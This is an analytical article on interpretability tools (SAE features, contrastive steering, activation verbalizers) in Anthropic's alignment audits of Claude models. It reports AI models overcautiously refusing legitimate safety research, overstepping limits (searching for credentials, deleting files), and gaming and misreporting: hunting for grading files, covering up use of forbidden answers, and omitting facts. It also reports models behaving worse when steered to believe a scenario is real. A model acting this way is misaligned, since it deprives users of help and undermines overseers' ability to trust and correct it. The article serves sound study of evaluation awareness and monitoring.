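The researchers started with model diffing. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model taken during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After checking that the SAE also worked on other snapshots, they compared an early snapshot with the final model and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen on each set of prompts.

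Several of the features that rose most on misalignment tests related to fake or artificial text. "Fake or suspicious content" activates on false statements and invented terms, and promotes words such as "fraud". "Machine-generated text" promotes "lorem", the first word of a standard placeholder text. "Rationalism and AI safety" activates on discussions of AI safety and on text about the Rationalist movement, an online community closely linked to the field. The table gives the ranks of selected features on four sets of tests. A dash means the feature was not in the top ten.

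| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Harmful "how to" requests | 5 | – | – | 2 |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The honeypot column is the best evidence of the four because the researchers measured its activations only on the prompt. For the other three, they included the model's response, so a feature's activation could have risen only because the model had begun to write that it was in a test.

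The ranking also includes many features unrelated to tests. The top ten for honeypots included features for word fragments, the colons after JSON field names, and JavaScript code. Features for refusals, harmful requests and attempts to hijack a model's instructions rose too, which would fit a model that had simply become better at recognising wrongdoing. Anthropic sensibly picked out the features related to fakery because it already had reason to suspect evaluation awareness, but not every auditor would have reached the same hypothesis from the ranking alone.

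On honeypots, the features whose activation fell most included one for harmful AI characters with a mystical manner and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had become better aligned, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding that a persona feature drives misalignment. None of the features that changed related to deception or secrecy, but Anthropic warns that its experiments could have missed one.

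The researchers also compared versions of the model with a method that needs no SAE. Logit diff amplification, which two Goodfire researchers had described earlier in 2025, exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

amplified = target + α (target − previous)

If a word has a logit of 2 in the earlier model and 3 in the new one, setting α to 1 adds the difference of 1 again, which raises the logit to 4. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way, the model said more often, and earlier in its responses, that it was being tested. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated a scenario as real, while the amplified model objected that someone had designed the scenario to pressure it. This result supports the idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was aware of being tested without saying so, and a team could have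 obtained it without an SAE.

The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked directly. Anthropic concludes that the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that further training mainly made the fact that it was being tested more prominent in its processing.

### Inhibiting the features

Next, the researchers steered the model away from treating its situation as a test. They used the first four features in the table and six others, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". They found some of these six by checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test, and others by searching for features whose directions resembled a contrastive vector.

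The audit also used four contrastive vectors, each from a single pair of prompts. One contrasted the activations on the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario" with those on the last token of "The following is a real scenario". Another contrasted an AI in a simulated test conversation with an AI talking to a user.

To inhibit a feature, they subtracted its direction at every token:

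x' = x − k R (d_i / ‖d_i‖)

Here R is the average length of the residual-stream vector and k sets the strength, so every feature got a push of the same size. They subtracted a fixed multiple of each contrastive vector, and because these vectors had different lengths, the pushes differed in size.

This intervention is stronger than clamping a feature to zero, because it also pushes the model towards the opposite of the concept. The results therefore show how the model behaves when steered towards treating the scenario as real, which may differ from how it would behave if it had not noticed the test.

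The researchers ran the main experiment on 100 synthetic honeypots. Inhibiting any of the 14 vectors significantly reduced how often the model mentioned a test, and inhibiting some of them led to misaligned actions.

| Test set | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, with a vector inhibited | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0–5% for most vectors, at most 8–9% | About 11% |
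| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random SAE features at the same strength. This made the model mention tests somewhat less often, but never caused a misaligned action. That makes it less likely that inhibiting just any feature at this strength would have had the same effect. Ten is a small sample, though. If a quarter of all features could cause misaligned actions when inhibited, ten random ones would include none of them about 6% of the time.

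A contrastive vector seems to have produced the highest misalignment rate on the honeypots. Google DeepMind calls a vector from a single pair of prompts the best method and reports a rate of roughly 8% for it. Among the features, Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* singles out "fake or suspicious content", which greatly reduced mentions of testing and raised misaligned behaviour.

In one honeypot, the model has been sharing a company's techniques with students, and a compliance scan is about to reveal this. Without steering, the model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention being tested. When the researchers inhibited the vector that contrasts testing with conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal.

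Anthropic emphasises that the steered model was never worse than Claude Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, its 8 or 9 misaligned actions in 100 are too close to Claude Sonnet 4's 11 to show a real difference. The research sabotage tests support the claim much better, because the steered model misbehaved in only a few percent of cases, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. The financial crime tests are also encouraging, since the model rarely mentioned a test and still did nothing wrong.

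The honeypots were also very similar to scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned how to respond to this particular kind of test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* argues that developers who evaluate a model on synthetic honeypots should not also train it on them.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, which mentioned tests less often than the final model and sometimes misbehaved without steering. Inhibiting almost any of the vectors stopped the snapshot from mentioning tests. Its rate of misaligned actions rose more than the final model's, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on recognising tests. But the final model still mentioned tests under inhibition, so it may have behaved better partly because some of its awareness remained.

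### Longer audits

The researchers then inhibited the same vectors in automated audits, in which another model acts as an investigator and talks with the audited model over several turns. They used 50 sets of instructions and inhibited the vectors less strongly than in the first experiment, because the original strength damaged the model's output in longer conversations.

Several vectors again reduced mentions of testing and increased behaviour that the auditing model rated as misaligned. Anthropic names two that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, the "fake or suspicious content" feature and the contrastive vector for fictional and real scenarios. The strongest effects were significantly larger than those of random features. No setting produced more concerning behaviour than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 showed.

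In one audit, the model had to train a content filter and could access user data marked "do not use". Without steering, it left the data out because of the warning and the lack of user consent. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, it wrote that using the data violated the policy, but used the data anyway to get a better score. In another audit, it managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages. The unsteered model called the scenario a test and refused to take part, while the steered model described the poisonings as a "manageable trade-off".

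In most of the new misbehaviour, the model followed harmful instructions or went along with a scenario that led it towards wrongdoing. The researchers did not see it pursue harmful goals of its own. They found no evidence that it was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspect instead that recognising a test reminds it of its ethical principles. The practical problem is the same as with deception, because a model reminded only during tests will behave worse outside them.

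### Whether the features predict normal behaviour

A feature that affects the model's behavior when steered may matter much less when nobody interferes. The researchers therefore tested whether the natural activation of the first four features in the table could predict what the unsteered model would do. They used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned tests too often to leave enough cases for comparison. They collected 10 responses to each of the 100 honeypots, for a total of 1,000 transcripts.

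The features were modestly good at distinguishing transcripts that mentioned a test from those that did not. Among transcripts with no such mention, they predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Both results were weaker when the researchers used only activations on the prompt. Those activations are the same for all ten responses to a prompt, so they can show why one prompt leads to worse behaviour than another, but not why the model responds differently to the same prompt.

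Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small but real part of the variation in behaviour. The steering experiments suggest a much larger effect, but this is the only part of the audit that links the features to misaligned actions without intervening on the model.

### Other explanations for the results

The steered model may have misbehaved because steering damaged its reasoning, and Anthropic admits that steering may have impaired it somewhat. In the example with the deleted files, the model did not discuss the deletion, although models usually reason about such an action when they misbehave without steering. The researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand and removed garbled transcripts, but a model can lose some of its judgement while still writing clearly. They did not report the steered model's score on a general benchmark such as MMLU, although Anthropic had reported such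 scores in its 2024 study of steering.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, and in the example with the user data, the model understood the rule well enough to explain that it was breaking the rule. But the random features matched the SAE features only in size, and Anthropic describes no similar control for the contrastive vectors, one of which seems to have had the largest effect on the honeypots.

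Later work makes the choice of control look more important. In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the approach in a blackmail scenario with GLM-5, an open-weight model. According to the news site gentic.news, vectors on unrelated subjects, such as the placement of shelves, changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors about evaluation did. If so, a change in behaviour after steering is weak evidence that evaluation awareness caused the change. The experiment used a different model and different controls, so it does not overturn Anthropic's result with random features.

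A vector labelled as evaluation awareness could also represent ethical behaviour. Inhibiting it would then make the model behave worse even if evaluation awareness had no effect. Anthropic could not rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because neither the contrastive prompts nor the text that activates the features refers to good or bad conduct. Google DeepMind also doubts that this happened here, but considers it an important possibility to check.

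The "fake or suspicious content" feature has a more specific version of this problem. It responds to falsehoods in general, so inhibiting it could make the model more trusting, including towards people who give it harmful instructions. A more trusting model would go along with a leading scenario whether or not it recognised the scenario as a test, and Anthropic mostly saw this kind of misbehaviour. The audit did not include a test that could separate the two explanations, such as checking whether the steered model also became easier to deceive in ordinary conversations.

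Steering might also make the model mention tests less often without making it recognise them less often. In a post about Anthropic's next audit, Hua suggested steering at several layers until the model no longer mentions tests at all, which would make him slightly more confident that unstated awareness had also fallen. A reply objected that this could suppress other traits, such as a willingness to say controversial things, while the awareness continued to influence the model.

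These questions are easier to settle in a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Before the audit appeared, Hua and others had been training models to act differently in tests and in deployment. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026), Hua, Qin and colleagues report that steering could make such a model show its deployment behaviour in a test. They computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so it could not simply have captured what the training added. The method can therefore work, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 might represent tests in a more complicated way than a model trained to have one simple difference in behaviour.

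### Features compared with contrastive vectors

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the audit to explain its change of direction. The team wrote that Anthropic's ability to evaluate a frontier model had broken and that "interpretability researchers were able to fix it". It also wrote that SAEs had not beaten a contrastive vector at this task, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

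The claim comparing features with contrastive vectors is the more convincing of the two. Making each contrastive vector took only two short prompts and no SAE. In the longer audits, one feature and one contrastive vector stood out, so neither method was clearly better. When Templeton and colleagues compared the methods in 2024, contrastive vectors made from one or two examples mostly did worse than features. However, the audit was not designed to compare the methods, and the two kinds of vector differed in strength.

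Unlike the contrastive vectors, the SAEs produced a list of what had changed inside the model before anyone had chosen a concept to test, and features about fakery were near the top. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, likewise calls SAEs "pretty great" for finding unexpected hypotheses. In this case the hypothesis was hardly a surprise, since the model had mentioned testing in more than 80 of 100 honeypots. The features mainly added evidence that the change had also occurred inside the model and was already visible while the model was reading the prompt.

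The audit exposed a weakness in the tests and gave a rough idea of its size, but saying that researchers fixed the evaluation goes too far. Google DeepMind itself says the steering only partly solved the problem. Inhibition produced misaligned actions on some tests and none on others, and nobody knows how often the model would take such actions if it believed every scenario was real. Google DeepMind also says the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass, whereas Anthropic found no sign of that motive.

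Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model separately, could not rule out that the low rates of deception it measured were partly due to evaluation awareness. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an argument that evaluation awareness cannot be the main reason for the good results, because some tests looked just like ordinary use and the model could not have recognised them. A reply points out that a model with hidden goals would do best to misbehave only when it was confident that nobody was testing it, so good behaviour in a realistic test would prove little.

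Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounts for some but not all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. It judged the model very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems released so far, based on its whole alignment assessment, which also relied heavily on behavioural tests. It recommended that developers make audits of model internals a standard part of testing before release. It also called for more realistic tests, because even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not show what it does in real use.

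## November 2025 to 2026: features in later Claude audits and in training oversight

Anthropic kept using SAE features after its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but changed how it used them. In the audits of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), researchers used features mainly to interpret puzzling conversations. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners for cyber defence in April 2026, they also used features to search training transcripts for signs of trouble. Over the same months, Anthropic stopped using features in its steering experiments on evaluation awareness and adopted a new tool that describes activations in words.

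| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining single transcripts | SAE features | SAE features, attribution graphs, activation oracles | SAE features, activation verbalizers |
| Searching training transcripts | A hand-picked set of features | Features for listed concepts, filtered by Claude | The same at larger scale, with clustering and human review |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness | SAE features and contrastive vectors | Contrastive vectors | Contrastive vectors |
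| Comparing training snapshots | SAE features | SAE features | SAE features, without a clear result |

### An omission in Claude Opus 4.5

In one automated audit of an early version of Opus 4.5, the auditing model supplied fake search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Opus told the user that interpretability research was making interesting progress and did not mention the search results.

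Anthropic examined the conversation with an SAE of about 3 million features on the model's middle layer. A feature for prompt injections, text planted in a web page or document to manipulate a model that reads it, activated on the search results. Features for ignoring prompt injections and for "holding back one's true thoughts" activated before the reply, and a "fake explanations" feature activated during it.

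Anthropic trains Claude to disregard prompt injections, and these labels suggest that the model had also learned to leave them out of its replies. Users may often prefer this, but the model also seemed to represent the omission as concealment. The researchers then ran the same features over a random sample of reinforcement learning transcripts and found the pattern in a number of them. In one, the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters and did not mention it. A keyword search based on the first conversation would probably have missed this one.

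A method that needs no SAE largely supported this account. The researchers had the model write the user's next message, or an analysis of the conversation, instead of another reply as the assistant. The model often identified the search results as planted, and in 12 of 30 analyses it acknowledged that the reply could count as uncooperative or deceptive. The features also showed timing, since the one for ignoring injections was active before the model began its answer. Anthropic responded by calling for more research into how it trains models against prompt injection.

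The same audit showed that a feature's label can mislead. A feature labelled "fraud/deception" responds to scams, often ones involving a false identity, and makes the model more likely to produce words such as "fake" and "disguise". It also activated when users asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. Anthropic found this somewhat concerning because training a model to play humans might strengthen its representations of deception. It also suggested a benign explanation, that the model checks whether a roleplay is deceptive before taking part.

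A simpler possibility is that the feature responds to pretence in general and its label is too narrow. Anthropic could have checked this with text about open pretence, such as stage acting, but reports no such test. Either way, an alarm based on this feature would go off during a lot of innocent roleplay.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the wrong number

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used features alongside attribution graphs and activation oracles. An attribution graph traces how features at earlier layers and positions contribute to later features and to the output. An activation oracle is a language model that receives the activation vector at one token and describes in text what the vector represents. Anthropic used a fine-tuned copy of an early version of Opus 4.6 as the oracle.

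In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. The graph showed that this first impression was misleading.

According to the graph, the model had worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it reported the result, one pathway promoted a number ending in 92, from the tool's output. Another promoted a number ending in 91, from the earlier calculation, and this pathway determined what the model wrote. Features for deception and false information activated on tokens after 491. In a transformer that writes from left to right, activity at a later token cannot affect an earlier one, so those activations did not cause the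 false report. The model seems to have detected the mismatch afterwards and left it uncorrected. An auditor who relied only on the feature labels would probably have reported that the model lied deliberately.

Features also helped explain why Claude refused some reasonable requests to help with AI safety research. The refusal rate on a set of these requests fell from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models to 14% for Opus 4.6. In one refusal, the model said that making safety tests more realistic would "undermine" them. This makes little sense, and the researchers wondered whether it was a pretext. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model read the request. When it gave its reason, no features for concealment or false excuses became active. Anthropic concluded that the model had sincerely mistaken the request for a harmful one. The active features support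 this conclusion, but the absence of the others is weaker evidence, because an SAE may have no feature for a given concept.

Anthropic does not examine every model this closely. It released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same month as Opus 4.6, but the contents list of Sonnet 4.6's system card has no section on model internals. Anthropic says it reported the Sonnet 4.6 tests in somewhat less detail because the model did not advance the frontier.

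### The training monitor

A release audit examines a finished or nearly finished model, when problems are expensive to fix. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore used features to look for concerning behaviour as it arose. It had tried a simpler version on Opus 4.6, but never on this scale. The procedure has six steps:

1. Researchers choose concepts to watch for. Their list included deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.
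2. An automated pipeline builds matched pairs of texts that differ in whether they contain a concept, and uses them to find the corresponding SAE features. Researchers add other features that they noticed while studying individual transcripts.
3. At intervals, the program samples transcripts from post-training and records each feature's highest activation in each one.
4. It flags a transcript if that peak is in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
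5. A pipeline based on Claude sorts the flagged transcripts into clusters. It drops clusters in which the feature activated for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction.
6. After another filter for notable or concerning behaviour, researchers read the worst clusters themselves.

The last two steps are essential because a flag on its own means very little. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them whether or not anything is wrong. With m independent features, the share of transcripts flagged at least once is

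1 − 0.99^m

For 50 features, that is about 40%. The real share would be lower because related features tend to activate together. Anthropic does not say how many features it monitored. Using the peak activation may also favour long transcripts, because a feature has more chances to reach a high value in them.

Anthropic never used the activations as a direct training signal. Penalising a feature could teach a model to continue the behaviour but represent it differently, and the monitor would then no longer detect it. The company sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor had revealed. This carries less risk because correcting a faulty task does not reward the model for suppressing a particular feature.

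The system card does not state how many transcripts the monitor flagged, how many of those were false alarms or how many problems it missed. It also does not compare the monitor with simpler ones, although two would have been easy to set up. The first is a contrastive vector or an activation probe, which could use the matched texts from the second step. The second is a language model that reads the transcripts directly. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate how concerning they were. The published examples show that the monitor can find real problems, but not that features find more of them than simpler methods or find them more efficiently.

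### What the monitor found

In one flagged episode, Mythos Preview searched the file system for anything about how its work would be scored, and eventually found files that specified the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. Anyone reading the model's commands could have noticed the episode, so the feature was mainly useful for finding it among many transcripts.

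The second episode is harder to spot from the text. A task required the model to delete some files, but a bug left it without the tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While the model considered this plan, a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing activated. Anthropic is concerned that if training rewards a model for something it represents as wrong, the model might learn to ignore restrictions elsewhere, as OpenAI's misaligned models had generalised from bad advice. The feature drew attention to a faulty training task, though it does not prove that the model regarded its plan as wrong.

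Anthropic also studied two conversations from internal use of earlier versions of the model, in which it did something wrong and then covered it up. In one, its instructions prohibited it from reading certain records, which contained the answer to its task. It came across the answer by accident, submitted it without saying how it got it, and altered another part of its submission to look less suspicious.

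No concerning features were active when the model made the original mistake, which supports the view that it was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active during the cover-up. The model also discussed in its written reasoning how to make the submission look plausible, so a careful reader could have caught the cover-up without an SAE. The features were more useful for judging the original mistake, because a transcript alone may not show whether it was an accident or a deliberate search. Anthropic did not observe this kind of cover-up in the final version.

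### Why amplifying a bad feature led to refusals

Earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes pursued a user's goal too aggressively. In one conversation, the model lacked the login credentials for a step the user wanted and searched for them in places it should have left alone. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" activated on and off throughout and peaked when the model suggested an especially risky method.

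Anthropic found that turning this feature up strongly reduced the model's search for credentials, usually because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Turning the feature down also reduced the search, but because the model never considered looking for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means. The refusals appeared at steering strengths well below those that make text incoherent, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain them.

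In some other situations, moderate steering towards such a feature made the bad action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic thinks these features represent both an action and the fact that it is bad. A small push mainly brings the action to mind, while a large one triggers guilt or refusal. A simple invented formula shows how two such effects can combine. Let s be the steering strength, and suppose the log-odds of the bad action change by

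2s − s²

The first term represents the pull of the idea, and the second represents the growing tendency to refuse. At s = 1, the action becomes more likely. At both s = 3 and s = −1, the change is −3, so the action becomes much less likely. A single formula cannot show that the suppression at negative strengths has a different cause from the refusals.

Anthropic tested whether the feature has a negative meaning by comparing its direction with a set of emotion vectors, which are contrastive vectors made from stories in which characters experience a given emotion. The ten most similar vectors were all for negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This fits the explanation, but the cosine similarity for those three was only 0.13. Vectors for such closely related emotions probably also overlap, so the ten matches are not independent evidence.

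The finding makes features harder to use for safety. A strong activation may come before a harmful action or before a refusal, so a monitor still has to check what the model did next. Turning down every feature with an alarming label to make a model safer might also weaken its representation of an action as wrong. Anthropic had seen a similar mismatch between a feature's label and its effect in 2024, when amplifying "gender bias awareness" made Claude 3 Sonnet's answers more biased.

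When the researchers looked for causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked, contrastive vectors were more informative than single features. They cut real conversations off just before the destructive action and had the model continue them while steering it with SAE features, emotion vectors or persona vectors, which come from contrasting samples in which the model plays different personalities. The reliable effects that Anthropic describes came from the emotion and persona vectors. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, or towards a cautious or perfectionist personality, had the opposite effect.

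### Changes that features could not explain

Anthropic had less success in explaining how training produced the aggressive behaviour. It took transcripts that ended just before a misaligned action and had the pretrained and post-trained models continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. The researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, and they found no clear relationship between a feature's effect and how much its activation had shifted.

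This is a serious difficulty for model diffing. Suppose feature i has activation f and raises the score for some action by e per unit of activation. Its contribution is the product ef. If training changes these values to f' and e', the contribution changes by

e'f' − ef = e(f' − f) + f'(e' − e)

Ranking by activation measures only the change in activation, f' − f. If the activation stays at 2 while the effect rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the feature's contribution grows from 0.2 to 1, but the ranking shows no change. The problem may be smaller after brief fine-tuning on narrow data, as in OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, than after full post-training.

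In some cases, the researchers used the far simpler method of searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour, and found examples that had directly reinforced it. They concluded that training on closely related behaviour may explain at least some of the changes better than a general shift inside the model.

The comparisons for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had also revealed less than the one for Sonnet 4.5. In Opus 4.5, a feature for narrative storytelling was among the ten that rose most on all three tests of misalignment in simulated workplaces. Anthropic was unsure what this meant, but suggested the model might increasingly be treating the scenarios as stories. In Opus 4.6, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy rose on honesty tests, and features for AIs in science fiction fell on misalignment tests. Anthropic saw no particularly concerning pattern. Results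 like these mostly confirm that training had its intended effect, which is reassuring but gives auditors little to act on.

### Evaluation awareness without features

Before training Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training tasks that resembled its honeypot tests, because it suspected these tasks had increased evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. It then repeated the steering experiments with SAE features and contrastive vectors. Suppressing evaluation awareness made Opus 4.5 behave slightly worse in automated audits, but suppressing random features had a similar, weaker effect. On tests of sycophancy and of cooperation with deception, random features sometimes changed the scores about as much as suppressing evaluation awareness did.

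From Opus 4.6 onwards, the suppression experiments used only contrastive vectors. Anthropic also replaced the random-feature controls with vectors made from pairs of unrelated sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. These controls resemble the tested vectors much more closely, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit described no such control. Anthropic does not explain why it stopped using features, but contrastive vectors had done about as well on Sonnet 4.5 with far less work.

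In Opus 4.6, suppressing the vector that contrasts testing with conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In an early version of Mythos Preview, suppressing any of three new vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. The steered model still behaved better than unsteered Opus 4.6.

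To check whether steering also reduced unstated awareness of being tested, Anthropic used its activation oracle to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response in a blackmail test. Steering almost eliminated statements about being tested and substantially reduced unstated awareness, but the measured rate of unstated awareness remained fairly high. The absolute figures depend on a generous rule that counted a response as aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentioned testing. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test in 2% of its descriptions, and these errors were independent, about 64% of responses with no such awareness would still count as aware.

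For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the same kind of tool, now renamed an activation verbalizer, at the start of each of the model's turns, after removing audits that openly mentioned testing. Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unstated. In about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions inside Anthropic, the verbalizer found unstated awareness only seven times. This control shows that the verbalizer does not detect awareness everywhere, although ordinary programming looks very different from a dramatic audit scenario. A probe built from a contrastive vector gave noisy results that agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's, so at least one of the two must be an imprecise measure of evaluation awareness.

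### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published the training method for its verbalizers in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that learn together. The activation verbalizer (AV) turns an activation vector h into a passage of text z, and the activation reconstructor (AR) tries to recover the vector from the text alone:

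z = AV(h)

ĥ = AR(z)

Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², much as it does for an SAE, but this autoencoder encodes h as ordinary language instead of a list of feature activations.

Both parts start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the source of h. At first, a copy produces nonsense when given activations, so the team trains both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The pair then explains about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Next, the reconstructor continues to train on its errors, while the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction. A penalty helps keep the text readable. The finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

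The verbalizer's main advantage over an SAE is that it can describe anything language can express, not just the concepts in a fixed dictionary, and its output needs no separate labelling. In one training episode, for example, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify such files, and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens. The SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but nothing about graders. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned the concept.

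That is plausible, given how many familiar concepts had no feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs. But the task instructions mentioned a reward, and a verbalizer is a language model, so it might have inferred a grader from traces of those instructions in the activations. Anthropic did not test whether any thought of a grader influenced the model's behavior.

A case from the Opus 4.6 audit is more convincing because the researchers found independent confirmation. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English messages in another language. When the model answered one such message in Russian, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that it had been treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. An SAE feature for Russia, active early in the same message, supported this explanation. The investigation led the team to a problem that engineers could fix: faulty training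 data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses were still in the original language.

### Invented detail

Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor produces roughly the right vector, whether or not the description is true, so a false statement on the right subject can be enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulation. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. They find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. In practice, they read many descriptions and look for recurring themes.

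SAE features fail differently from verbalizers. A wrong feature label is wrong every time the feature activates, so a researcher can collect examples and correct it, whereas a verbalizer can produce a new error at each token. This matters in an audit because a verbalizer's descriptions read like thoughts. A sentence about avoiding detection vividly suggests a motive, and readers are likely to treat it less cautiously than a feature label with a number beside it.

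In one of several checks, the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the verbalizer's description to refer to a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which shows that the descriptions imperfectly capture something the model uses. The team also gave automated auditors the model with the hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Auditors with natural language autoencoders identified the root cause more effectively than those with the baseline tools. They could succeed without the model's training data, which the successful human teams in the original game could search.

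SAEs may remain in use for large-scale monitoring because they require relatively little compute. The oracle for Opus 4.6 wrote 256 tokens for each activation. At that length, a full language model would have to generate 256,000 tokens to describe every position in a 1,000-token transcript. An SAE only needs to run its encoder at each position, in addition to the model itself. This would explain why Anthropic searched training transcripts with features and applied verbalizers to selected ones.

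### What outsiders can check

Anthropic released code and trained natural language autoencoders for several popular open models, and people can try them on Neuronpedia. Outsiders can therefore test the technique, but they can't test the findings about Claude because they have no access to its activations. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.5 before release, but its published conclusions are about the model's behaviour, not its features. No outside group appears to have repeated the steering results on Mythos Preview or measured the error rate of its training monitor.

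Anthropic has since released more models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The audits up to April 2026 do not show whether Anthropic still uses SAE features to examine these newer models.
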